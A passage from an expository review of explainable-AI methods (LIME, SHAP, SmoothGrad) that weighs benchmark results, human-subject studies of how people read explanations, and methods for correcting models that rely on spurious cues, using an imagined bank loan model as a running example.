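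The retrained network also does not have to use the same features as the original. If a bank deleted the debt ratio and retrained its model, the new model might rely on late payments instead and be almost as accurate, even if the original had relied on the debt ratio. ROAR measures how much information about the correct label is lost when the pixels are removed, so its results are stronger evidence about the data than about the network being explained. SmoothGrad's poor result gives reason to doubt that its brightest pixels are the most informative, but it does not prove that the maps misdescribe the network.

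### Benchmarks with known answers

The XAI-Bench benchmark uses artificial data drawn from known distributions, so researchers can calculate the correct scores instead of inferring faithfulness from changes in accuracy. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) used it to compare five explanation methods. According to the abstract of their July 2026 conference talk, the correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did. When features were highly correlated, MAPLE, which uses decision trees to choose the neighbourhood for a local linear fit, did better than the methods based on Shapley values. All the methods tended to get worse as the number of features grew, especially LIME, and exact calculations became infeasible beyond ten features. Alkhonini and Fkih recommend repeating such tests with several random seeds.

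These findings fit the dispute over absent features, but part of SHAP's difficulty could come from how a benchmark defines a correct score. If the benchmark calculates correct scores conditionally, marginal SHAP loses points whenever features correlate, even if it correctly gives zero to a feature the model does not use.

In *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) tested explanations against known effects in a simulated steel furnace. The simulation calculates how much each setting, such as the power of the electric arc, affects the carbon content of the steel. The researchers trained models on about 10,000 simulated batches. A variant of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at each input's ten nearest neighbours in the data, did well when the model was accurate. LIME and SHAP did not recover the true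 effects, even without added noise in the data.

The comparison is unfair to LIME and SHAP in two ways. The true answers are slopes, and Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure favours methods that estimate slopes. They also multiply every method's scores by the feature values before comparing them, although a SHAP score already includes the value. Suppose a linear model has a weight of 2, the feature's value is −3 and the background is 0. The true slope becomes 2 × (−3) = −6. SHAP's score is already −6, so multiplying it by −3 gives +18, which has the wrong sign even though the SHAP score was calculated perfectly.

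Another limitation is that the score compares explanations of a furnace model with answers about the furnace itself. If the model has learned a false relationship, an explanation that faithfully reports it will lose points. This may be acceptable to an engineer who wants to understand the furnace, but an auditor looking for the model's mistakes needs such explanations to score well.

A benchmark can avoid this problem by using a model that people can read directly. OpenXAI includes tests that compare explanations with the weights of a logistic regression. These weights are also slopes, on the log-odds scale, so the tests favour SmoothGrad over SHAP for the same reason as before. Success on a logistic regression is also weak evidence of performance on a curved model, where the neighbourhood and the background matter more. Bilodeau and colleagues change a feature and run the model again, which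 works on the bank's real model, however complex it is.

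## Do the explanations match what people expect, and do people read them correctly?

A refused loan applicant could misread a correct chart of SHAP scores by taking the long bar for her debt ratio to mean that paying off some debt will get her the loan. Only experiments with people can show how common such misreadings are. Researchers have tested whether explanations agree with human judgement, whether people can predict the model's output from them, and whether they help people notice the model's mistakes.

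### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most papers on explanation methods don't test the explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 of them had terms such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. The team read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, included a study with people.

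The true share is probably higher, because the team did not read the other 18,001 papers. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" close to a word such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but "study" was not on the list, so it could miss an abstract that only mentioned a "user study". Suh and colleagues also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues in which one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences tested explanations on users. Even if the keyword search missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would be only 7%.

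The 128 studies also vary in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many recruited students instead of the intended users. Some simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

### Agreement with human judgement

Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with human intuition on two small problems, using participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. In the first, a patient with a fever and a cough has a sickness score of 2, while a patient with only one of the two symptoms scores 5 and a patient with neither scores 0. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the fever and the cough. In the second, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned $5, one dollar for each correct answer by the best of them. Fifty-two people divided the money among the three men.

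SHAP gives each symptom a score of 1, the average of the 5 it adds if it comes first and the −3 it adds if it comes second. It gives the three men $3, $2 and nothing. LIME can produce stranger scores. With the kernel from the earlier two-feature example, it would give each symptom about −0.33, which implies that a patient with no symptoms is the sickest. Lundberg and Lee report that people agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the other methods.

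However, they show only the most common answer in each group, so the size of SHAP's advantage is unknown. The task also suits SHAP, because it asks people to divide up a total and SHAP's scores add up to that total. The test is still better than most in one respect, because the participants knew the model's rule and could judge an explanation of the model itself.

People who don't know the rule a model follows can only compare an explanation with what they believe about the world. Their agreement is a weak test of the explanation, because a correct explanation of a faulty model should surprise them. For example, one pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as lower-risk.

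Clinicians' trust seems to depend partly on whether explanations match what they expect. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes workshops and a pilot study of LIME in which clinicians found that local explanations increased their trust, particularly when the key features matched their medical knowledge. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of SHAP with 112 clinicians and developers. The developers cared most about understanding the model, while the clinicians cared most about whether the explanation was medically plausible.

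Opinion surveys tend to favour SHAP. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* reports that 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report a language model wrote from SHAP scores "increases trust" in a heartbeat classifier. In a pilot study described in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians rated a SHAP plot of the whole model 4.5 out of 5 on average, and LIME's explanations of single patients 3.1. The two displays differ in scope as well as method, so the gap does not fairly measure SHAP's advantage over LIME.

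People's opinions of an explanation also do not reliably predict its effect on them. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ratings did not predict how well explanations helped people work out what the model would do with a changed input. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a clinical study by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how useful people said explanations were and how much they were influenced by them.

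### Reading the charts

Specialists can misread explanations too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a readable type of additive model, and surveyed 197 data scientists about the same tools. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and the researchers concluded that data scientists trust such tools too much. Galinkin cites this study as evidence of misuse and over-reliance. The study supports that claim but doesn't show that data scientists would do better without the tools.

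Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, compared LIME and SHAP. They recruited 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science, most of whom had never used an explanation method. They randomly assigned 24 to LIME and 22 to SHAP. Both groups saw explanations of a neural network that used five features to classify Boston homes as low, medium or high priced.

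In a trial run, participants relied on their existing beliefs about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the charts, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. This makes the experiment a better test of whether people can read the charts, but a less realistic one, since a loan officer would know what each feature means.

Participants studied explanations of three low-priced homes, then answered questions about two other homes, such as which two features had the most influence and how the value of F1 affected the probability of a low price. They gained 2 points for each correct answer and lost 1 for each wrong one. The SHAP group averaged 13.7 points and the LIME group 11.4, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

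The SHAP group's average fell from 8.2 points on the first home to about 5.5 on the second, for which the network was less confident. The LIME group's average hardly changed. Jalali and colleagues conclude that SHAP explanations are harder to understand when the model is close to choosing a different class. But they tested only one home of each kind, so something else about the second home could have caused the drop.

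Participants also misjudged their own understanding. Of 20 people asked which home was more difficult, 15 said the first, but none of those 15 answered the questions about the second home correctly.

The design of the charts caused some of the confusion. SHAP's plots changed scale from one home to the next, so a feature with a tiny score could have a long bar. Eight people in the SHAP group said this misled them. LIME labelled the same feature with different ranges for different homes, such as 0.26 to 0.36 for one and below 0.26 for another, probably because it divides features into quartiles. The ranges confused some readers but also provided a threshold, and the LIME group did better on questions about F1 alone.

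Clinicians made far fewer mistakes in a recent test of SHAP. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians the interface of a sepsis diagnostic tool for real patients, with and without SHAP scores (*Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*). Each clinician completed eight assessments. They interpreted the scores correctly in 235 of the 240 (98%), and all 30 preferred the interface with SHAP.

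The clinicians also reported in all 240 assessments that SHAP had improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result, including the five in which they misinterpreted the scores. The study's main outcomes were correct interpretation and reported understanding, not the accuracy of diagnoses, so it is good evidence that clinicians can read a SHAP display, but not that they make better decisions with one.

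### Predicting what the model will do

Someone can read every bar correctly and still be unable to predict the model's output for another case. In Jalali and colleagues' next task, participants saw explanations for one home from each price class, then had to predict the network's output for two more homes, both of which it had misclassified. The SHAP group predicted correctly in 15 of 44 answers (34%) and the LIME group in 20 of 48 (42%), which was not a significant difference. Random guessing among the three classes would be right 33% of the time, although participants could also answer that they did not know.

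Many people in the SHAP group gave the home's true price class instead of the network's wrong prediction. That was a sensible guess, since the network was right 93% of the time, but it suggests they were thinking about the home rather than the network.

The researchers then showed participants more explanations, including some of misclassified homes and counterfactual examples, and repeated the questions. The share of correct answers rose to 52% for SHAP and 65% for LIME. Jalali and colleagues recommend including such examples in explanations. The advice is plausible, but participants answered the same questions about the same two homes, so practice could account for some of the improvement. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell from it how much LIME or SHAP helped.

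*Evaluating Explainable AI*, by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, measured people's predictions before and after they saw explanations. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward version of the test, they went through four steps:

1. They studied 16 examples with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's outputs for new inputs.
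3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the new inputs a second time.

Participants saw explanations only for the examples they studied before the test, so the explanations could not give away the answers. Hase and Bansal also balanced the test inputs between correct and incorrect model outputs, so a participant who guessed the true label would predict the model's output correctly only half the time.

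They tested LIME and four other methods on census records and on short film reviews:

| Data | Average accuracy before explanations (all participants) | Change with LIME | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 70.7% | +11.3 points | +2.4 to +20.1 |
| Film reviews | 62.7% | +1.0 point | −8.6 to +10.6 |

The result for census records is one of the clearest in LIME's favour. Seeing the test inputs twice could explain part of the increase, but people who used the other methods also saw them twice and improved by only 0.3 to 5.3 points. For film reviews, the interval is too wide to rule out a useful benefit.

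The gain on census records could be due to chance. The 39 completed tests were spread over ten combinations of method and dataset, so only a handful of people used LIME on these records. And even if no method had any effect, ten independent comparisons at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

However, a difference between tables and texts would make sense. Every census record has the same features, so a person who learns that education raises the output can apply this to the next record. Each film review uses different words, so LIME's weights for one review may be of little use for understanding another.

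The most relevant experiment for SmoothGrad is in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022). About 1,150 people studied example predictions from image classifiers, either with explanations from SmoothGrad or another attribution method, or with no explanations. They then predicted the classifiers' decisions on new images. The benefit of explanations varied widely between tasks. Some methods helped people recognise when a classifier had learned a misleading cue, but none helped with ordinary photographs from ImageNet. The usual automatic measures of faithfulness were poor predictors of which methods helped people.

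*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a counterfactual version of the test for a model of weekly data. It changed one of the most influential features and asked a judge whether the output would be higher, lower or about the same. With SHAP scores, the judge was right in 53% of 120 cases. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time, and always answering "higher" 47%, because 28 of the 60 changes raised the output. Adding a written explanation raised accuracy to 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge's confidence was about 4.0 with or without the text.

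The weak result is unsurprising because SHAP scores need not show the direction of a small change. It is safer to treat the result as evidence about the information in the scores than about human readers. Some researchers now use language models as judges in such tests because they are cheaper than people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can answer without using the explanation, so a high test score may reflect the model's prior knowledge.

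### Noticing errors and making decisions

An explanation can make people trust a model more without making their decisions more accurate. Suppose a program advises a loan officer on 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, she accepts 72 of the 80 correct recommendations and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she gets 82 decisions right. With explanations, she accepts 76 of the correct recommendations but rejects only 6 of the wrong ones, so she still gets 82 right. She now accepts 14 wrong recommendations instead of 10.

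*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern. Online participants either judged whether reviews were positive or answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. For the reviews, some of the explanations were words highlighted with LIME. People who received the AI's recommendations were more accurate than people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve accuracy further, but it made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

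Galinkin cites this experiment to show that the mere presence of an explanation can increase trust, and the results support this. They provide weaker support for his claim that using explanations may be worse than not using them, because overall accuracy did not fall. In the imaginary example, the bank would be worse off only if accepting incorrect advice cost it more than rejecting correct advice.

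*How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) tested LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which uses Saabas's approach to decision trees. A few professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions using the transaction data alone, the data with a model's fraud score, or the data with both the score and an explanation.

The analysts were most accurate, but also slowest, with the data alone. They were less accurate with the fraud score, and adding explanations from any of the three methods made up only part of the difference. A company that cared only about accuracy should therefore have shown just the data, but if it was going to show the score anyway, it should have added an explanation. The analysts liked LIME least, probably because its explanations varied little from case to case.

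People can also rely on an AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants first answered questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence had increased. The researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. If that was true of these questions, participants would have done much better by always accepting its answer. The explanations helped no more when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

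#### Doctors and wrong advice

Experiments with doctors raise similar concerns, although those that studied wrong advice mostly tested other kinds of explanation. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians and found that half trusted false AI diagnoses. This figure covers all the explanation displays they tested, so it doesn't show how many physicians would have trusted the same diagnoses without an explanation.

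*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) measured where physicians looked during simulated cases. They gave significantly more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, which suggests they noticed something was wrong. But they did not give noticeably more attention to any of the four types of explanation when the recommendation was unsafe. An explanation is unlikely to help physicians catch an error if they don't look more closely at the explanation when they are suspicious.

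#### Better results in medicine

Other medical studies are more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, found that explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments (73%). Of the 34 studies that measured effects on decisions, 23 (68%) found better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. In one of those 23 studies, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnoses rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad maps.

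An improvement of six percentage points could matter a great deal to patients, but the maps may not have caused it. Many of the reviewed studies compared accuracy before and after AI assistance, and a doctor who receives both a diagnosis and a map might improve because of the diagnosis alone. To measure the map's effect, researchers need a comparison group that sees the AI's diagnosis without the map.

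Comparing two kinds of explanation avoids part of this problem. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes one such comparison, a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues (2024). Radiologists who saw local explanations based on features were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice than those who saw explanations based on typical examples. They were largely unaware of this influence. The result is encouraging for local explanations in general, which include those from LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP, but it doesn't show whether either kind was better than no explanation.

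In the pilot study of LIME with clinicians in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, trust and diagnostic accuracy rose overall with local explanations, although over-reliance remained a concern. The clinicians had received a short introduction to reading the explanations, which may have helped. Some workshop participants still thought the charts could be confusing and slow to read in a busy clinic, especially when several features combined to produce a diagnosis.

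The effect can also depend on expertise. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 experiment on diagnosing skin conditions, in which Xu and colleagues compared an AI's prediction and confidence alone with three kinds of explanation: similar images, heat maps of influential regions, and text from a language model. The title of the *Nature Medicine* paper refers to "divergent impacts" on clinicians and lay people. A bank should therefore be careful about testing explanations only on loan officers if applicants will also receive them.

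### Training, display or task?

SHAP users read the scores correctly 98% of the time in one study but predicted the model correctly only 34% of the time in another. Such different results are easier to understand if one looks at what each study asked people to do:

| Study | Methods | Task | Comparison without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lundberg and Lee | SHAP, LIME | Divide credit between inputs | No |
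| Kaur and colleagues | SHAP | Use and describe the charts | No |
| Jalali and colleagues | LIME, SHAP | Read charts and predict the model | No |
| Watson and colleagues | SHAP | Interpret scores | Yes, for preference |
| *Evaluating Explainable AI* | LIME | Predict the model | Yes |
| Colin and colleagues | SmoothGrad | Predict the model | Yes |
| Gagan Bansal and colleagues | LIME | Make decisions with AI advice | Yes |
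| Jesus and colleagues | LIME, SHAP | Make decisions with a fraud score | Yes |

The task probably explains much of the difference. Watson and colleagues asked clinicians to interpret displayed scores, while Jalali and colleagues asked people to predict the output for a new home that the network had misclassified. The clinicians also knew what the features meant, so they might have guessed correctly which measurements raised the risk of sepsis without learning much from the chart. People couldn't guess the effect of a feature labelled "F3" in the same way.

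Training may matter too, although the evidence is indirect. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* studied 156 nurses whose hospital used SHAP to explain their work schedules and gave them an hour of training. About half (82) regularly looked at the explanations, and nurses who used them more tended to be more satisfied (correlation 0.46). But satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look, and the researchers did not test whether anyone understood the scores. In Jalali and colleagues' study, more experienced people scored higher than less experienced people with SHAP but lower with LIME. The less experienced people also spent longer on the questions, so careful reading may have made up for their lack of experience.

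Changing how an explanation is displayed is easier than changing how its readers are trained. To separate the effect of an explanation's format from that of its content, Kostopoulou, Kinross and Toni (2024) explained predictions of cancer risk with SHAP charts and with a simpler method, Occlusion-1, shown as either charts or text. The format often mattered more than the method, which suggests that some complaints about SHAP are really about its charts. Fixed scales would address the problem that misled Jalali and colleagues' participants, without changing how SHAP calculates its scores.

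A display could also give people different explanations for different purposes. Most of the heart specialists and other staff interviewed in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* thought SHAP was excellent for a quick overview and often sufficient. Eight wanted to combine it with other types, ideally including counterfactual explanations, which show how the prediction would change if the patient's data were different. Combining SHAP with counterfactuals is sensible because people can use them to answer different questions, but it would take more time to read. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, a combination of four methods got some of the best ratings but did not clearly improve people's predictions.

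A bank could test its own display by randomly dividing loan officers into four groups. The first would see only the application, the second would also see the model's output, and the third would see the output with its explanation. The fourth would see the output with another applicant's explanation. Galinkin cites research in which people tended to believe an algorithm even when its explanations were completely random, and the fourth group would show whether loan officers do the same. If this group accepted the model's advice as often as the third, the officers would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. The bank should include enough applications that the model got wrong, and count separately how often each group accepted correct and incorrect advice.

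## Can people use the explanations to improve a model?

Galinkin uses "usability" to mean that people can use an explanation to fix the model. A developer who correctly reads an explanation of a loan model could fix it for every applicant, while a loan officer's misreading may lead to a mistake on one application.

Such a modification takes several steps. Suppose SHAP gives a customer's identification number a large score in the bank's model (the case is imaginary):

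1. **Notice the fault.** A developer sees the score and knows that an arbitrary number should not affect a loan.
2. **Find its cause.** The bank issued one block of numbers at a branch where many borrowers defaulted.
3. **Choose a change.** The developer can drop the column, correct the data, or penalise the model during training for relying on the number.
4. **Retrain the model.**
5. **Test it on new data.** The new applicants should come from outside the records that contained the fault.

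The score helps most with the first step. Here it also suggests the change, because nobody would want to keep the column.

Other faults are harder to fix from a score. In the pneumonia model, a correct explanation would point to asthma, but deleting that column would not solve the problem. The training records would still contain the asthma patients' good outcomes, and might not show that these patients received more intensive treatment. Features that the bank never recorded and wrong labels in the training data have no score.

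### Removing words from a text classifier

The most direct evidence that people can improve a model with LIME comes from the paper that introduced it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts contain accidental clues, such as author names and header lines. The classifier was right for 94.0% of test posts from the same newsgroups, but for only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. The researchers also removed many of the clues by hand and trained a second version, which scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%).

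People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw explanations of both classifiers and had to choose which would work better in the real world. Each person saw six messages with up to six highlighted words per explanation. Most chose correctly, even though the worse classifier had the higher test score.

Explaining single predictions is a slow way to find a general fault, so Ribeiro and colleagues also developed a method for choosing which explanations to show people. The method gives each word an importance based on its scores across all the messages, then looks for the set of messages whose explanations cover the greatest total importance. A message adds nothing if its explanation contains only words already covered. Finding the best set is too slow, so the method adds one message at a time, always choosing the one that increases coverage most. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible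 coverage.

In the next experiment, people tried to improve the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten messages with ten highlighted words and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, without the words that person had marked, which gave ten new classifiers. They repeated the process with five more people for each new classifier, and then once more, to get 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes per person on average, so each final classifier needed less than 11 minutes of human work. Average accuracy on the websites increased, although the participants had no training in machine learning and did not know about the website test.

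The classifiers did better when the program chose the messages for coverage than when it chose them at random. People removed about 200 words with the coverage method and 157 with random selection. Of the 200 words, 174 were removed by at least half of the participants.

This experiment included retraining the classifier and testing it on new data, which few studies of explanations do. But both groups used LIME, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on it. People might have found many of the same words in the raw messages, or in a list of the words most typical of each class. A short program could have removed some of the clues by deleting every header. Ribeiro and colleagues had also told participants to look for words to remove, so nobody had to discover that the classifier was faulty.

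### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues tested that discovery with a deliberately bad image classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which all of the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. The classifier then predicted "wolf" for any of 60 further photographs that had snow or a light background at the bottom.

They showed 27 graduate students ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight predictions were correct. The other two were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow, both of which the classifier got wrong. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions again:

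| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These changes are large, and the students named the actual fault. However, no group looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look, after being asked how the classifier told the animals apart. The fault was also easy to see, because snow filled the background and the two mistakes pointed to it. Almost half of the students had suspected it before they saw any explanation.

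LIME can reveal that an image classifier uses snow to tell wolves from huskies, but the explanation doesn't show how to fix this. Removing snow from a set of photographs is harder than deleting a word from a text classifier's vocabulary. The obvious solution is to collect pictures of wolves without snow and huskies with it.

### Correcting the model's reasons

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) builds such corrections into training. The method, CAIPI, repeatedly picks an example, predicts its label and shows a person the prediction with a LIME explanation. If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights irrelevant parts of the example, the person marks them. CAIPI then makes copies of the example, changes the marked parts but keeps the label, and retrains the model with the copies.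 For example, making five copies for each of three irrelevant words would add 15 training examples.

They tested this kind of correction on 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each picture had a 4 × 4 pixel patch in a random corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the patch depended on the class, so a network could classify them by the patch alone. In the test pictures, the shade was random.

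| Training | Accuracy on test pictures |
|---|---|
| No correction | 48% |
| One altered copy of each picture | 82% |
| Penalty on gradients | 85% |

With three or five altered copies, accuracy rose above 85%.

The improvement shows that the correction works, but LIME contributed little to it. The researchers had added the patches themselves and randomised the patch in copies of every training picture, so nobody had to find it in an explanation. In their other experiments, a program simulated the human and marked every irrelevant part without error, whereas real people would miss some.

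LIME's variation between runs was also a practical problem, so Teso and Kersting ran it ten times for each explanation and kept the parts it selected most often.

Seventeen undergraduates who knew the correct rule for classifying tiny black-and-white pictures watched a model learn. When they saw only its predictions, 35% believed that the model had learned the rule. The share was 65% when they also saw explanations that came to highlight the right pixels, and 12% when the explanations never highlighted them. The predictions were the same each time. People can therefore recognise a wrong reason when they already know the right one, but these students did not correct the model.

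#### Penalties during training

The gradient penalty in the table comes from *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which notes that tools such as LIME can help people find a model that is right for the wrong reasons but can't correct it. The paper's method penalises the model's gradients for inputs that an expert has marked as irrelevant. On several datasets, the resulting models did much better when test and training conditions differed.

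Researchers now call this approach explanation-guided learning. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) gives its general form:

minimise L_pred(f(X), Y) + λ · L_exp(ξ(f, X, Y), Ẽ)

The first term measures how badly the model f predicts the labels Y from the inputs X. The second term measures how far the explanation from the method ξ is from Ẽ, the explanation a person wants to see. λ sets how much the second term counts. The explanation method usually has to be differentiable, so that the training program can calculate how to reduce the second term. Gradients suit this much better than the random on/off copies that LIME and KernelSHAP use.

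The penalty lets the developer choose between models that fit the past data equally well. Suppose the bank measures debts (x₁) and late payments (x₂) on the same scale, and the two are equal for every past applicant. The correct risk score is x₁, and the model is w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the past data perfectly, including (0.5, 0.5). If the developer adds a penalty of λ·w₂², the only best solution is (1, 0). For a new applicant with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the model with weights (0.5, 0.5) gives a score of 0, while the corrected model gives the correct score of 1. More records of the same kind could not have shown which weights were correct, because debts and late payments are equal in all of them.

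Teso and Kersting created a similar situation with pictures made of 5 × 5 coloured squares, in which two different rules always gave the same label. Corrections pushed one type of model towards whichever rule the researchers chose, but had little effect on another type, which tends to spread its weights over many features. A correct explanation and a correct instruction may therefore not be enough to improve a model.

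A penalty can also improve the explanation more than the model. In the clothing pictures, a network could keep its output constant near each shade that occurs in training and change it steeply between those shades. Its gradients for the patch would then be zero on every training picture, although it still used the patch. The network with the gradient penalty evidently did not do this much, since its accuracy rose to 85%. But *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* raises the general concern that training a model to highlight the regions people expect may make its explanations look better without improving how it decides. Even an accurate outline of the object need not match the evidence that the network uses. A developer should therefore judge the correction by accuracy on data without the false clue rather than by the new explanations.

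### Is it the explanation or the extra human work?

In most of these methods, a person gives the model information that the labels did not contain. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) divides the field by whether methods need this extra annotation. Some have people outline the relevant part of an image, which is effective but expensive. Others need no annotation and instead require explanations and predictions to be consistent, but they can settle on meaningless regions.

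In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), when people highlighted the important region of each training image, the model reached a given accuracy with at most a third as many images, and sometimes only a tenth when there were very few images. The paper puts the price of a label at 1.2 cents and of a box around an object at 3.6 cents, and concludes that paying for both is more cost-efficient than collecting more labels.

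That conclusion depends on the size of the saving. If a highlight costs as much as a box, an image with both a label and a highlight costs 4.8 cents, four times as much as a label alone:

| Saving in images | Labels only | Labels and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 300 images, $3.60 | 100 images, $4.80 |
| Tenfold | 1,000 images, $12.00 | 100 images, $4.80 |

With a threefold saving, the bank would do better to buy more labels, unless the images themselves were expensive or the labels could not distinguish a real cause from a false one. The "explanations" in this study are also instructions that people give to the model, so the study is evidence that human knowledge about relevant regions is valuable, but not that LIME, SmoothGrad or SHAP helps people supply it.

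*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a method that changes an image until the classifier's prediction changes, after which a teacher decides whether to add the new image to the training data. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.) In some experiments the teacher is a person who sees the two images side by side. In others it is a program that checks whether the changes lie mostly inside or outside the region that matters. As a control, a "random teacher" accepts or rejects each image with equal probability. If the model improved as much with this teacher, the benefit would come from more varied training images, not from the feedback.

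Most of the paper's experiments use an "oracle" teacher, a second network trained on data without the false correlation. A bank that had such data could train its model on them directly. Using a human teacher is a more realistic test. A full comparison would also need a group that spends the same time marking irrelevant regions without seeing any explanation, because any advantage over that group would come from the explanation itself.

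### Selecting features with SHAP

Developers also use SHAP to decide which features to keep. They usually explain many predictions, average each feature's absolute scores, drop the features with the lowest averages and retrain the model. This can quickly shorten a list of hundreds of features, particularly if the model is accurate. If features are closely related, however, the ranking can be badly wrong.

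Suppose the bank has accidentally stored the debt ratio in three identical columns. The model gives each column a weight of 1/3, and gives a weight of 0.4 to the age of accounts, which is unrelated to debts. If every feature follows a standard normal distribution, the average absolute SHAP scores are about 0.27 for each debt column and 0.32 for the age of accounts. A developer who kept only the top feature would choose the age of accounts, which explains 14% of the variation in the model's output. Any one of the debt columns could explain the other 86%.

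SHAP also measures how much a feature changes the output, not whether it makes the output more accurate. If a model has memorised customer numbers, SHAP will give them high scores, so the selection would keep the column that the bank most needs to remove. A feature that matters can also score zero, as the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues imply. Averaging over many applicants makes an accidental zero less likely, but some zeros come only from KernelSHAP's default limit of ten features, so a developer who deleted every feature with a zero might lose useful ones.

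The safest use of SHAP here is to suggest which features to remove. The bank can then retrain the model without each suggested feature, or without a group of related features, and compare accuracy on new applicants. Testing all 23 features one at a time means training 23 more models, which is practical for most tabular data but not for a large neural network.

### Planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested which faults explanations can reveal in image networks. They introduced four kinds: a false clue in the background, wrong labels, weights reset to random values, and test images of a kind the network had never seen.

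For the false clue, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network classified empty backgrounds as "bird" or "dog" with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the clue. They then compared each method's maps with two ideal maps. The strict one highlights the whole background evenly and nothing else. The relaxed one highlights the background in the same pattern as the method's own map of a background without an animal. A similarity of 1 means identical maps:

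| Method | Strict ideal map | Relaxed ideal map |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The researchers judged that all three methods passed, but the exact scores depend heavily on the choice of ideal map. SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant that did well in the pixel-removal benchmark, scored 0.06 on the strict map and 0.89 on the relaxed one.

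The methods did worse at revealing wrong labels. The researchers reversed 10% of the training labels and compared explanations of the same image from a network trained with its right label and one trained with its wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps would hardly help anyone find the mislabelled images. The explanations may still be faithful, because one wrong label among thousands may not change which parts of an image a network uses. But a developer who suspects bad labels should use another tool.

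The maps were more misleading when the images were unfamiliar to the network. Networks trained on handwritten digits or animals gave maps for pictures of clothing that looked somewhat like those from a network trained on clothing, but for SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP, the rankings of pixels by importance were almost unrelated. Someone judging the maps by eye might see the outline of a shirt and conclude that the network was working properly.

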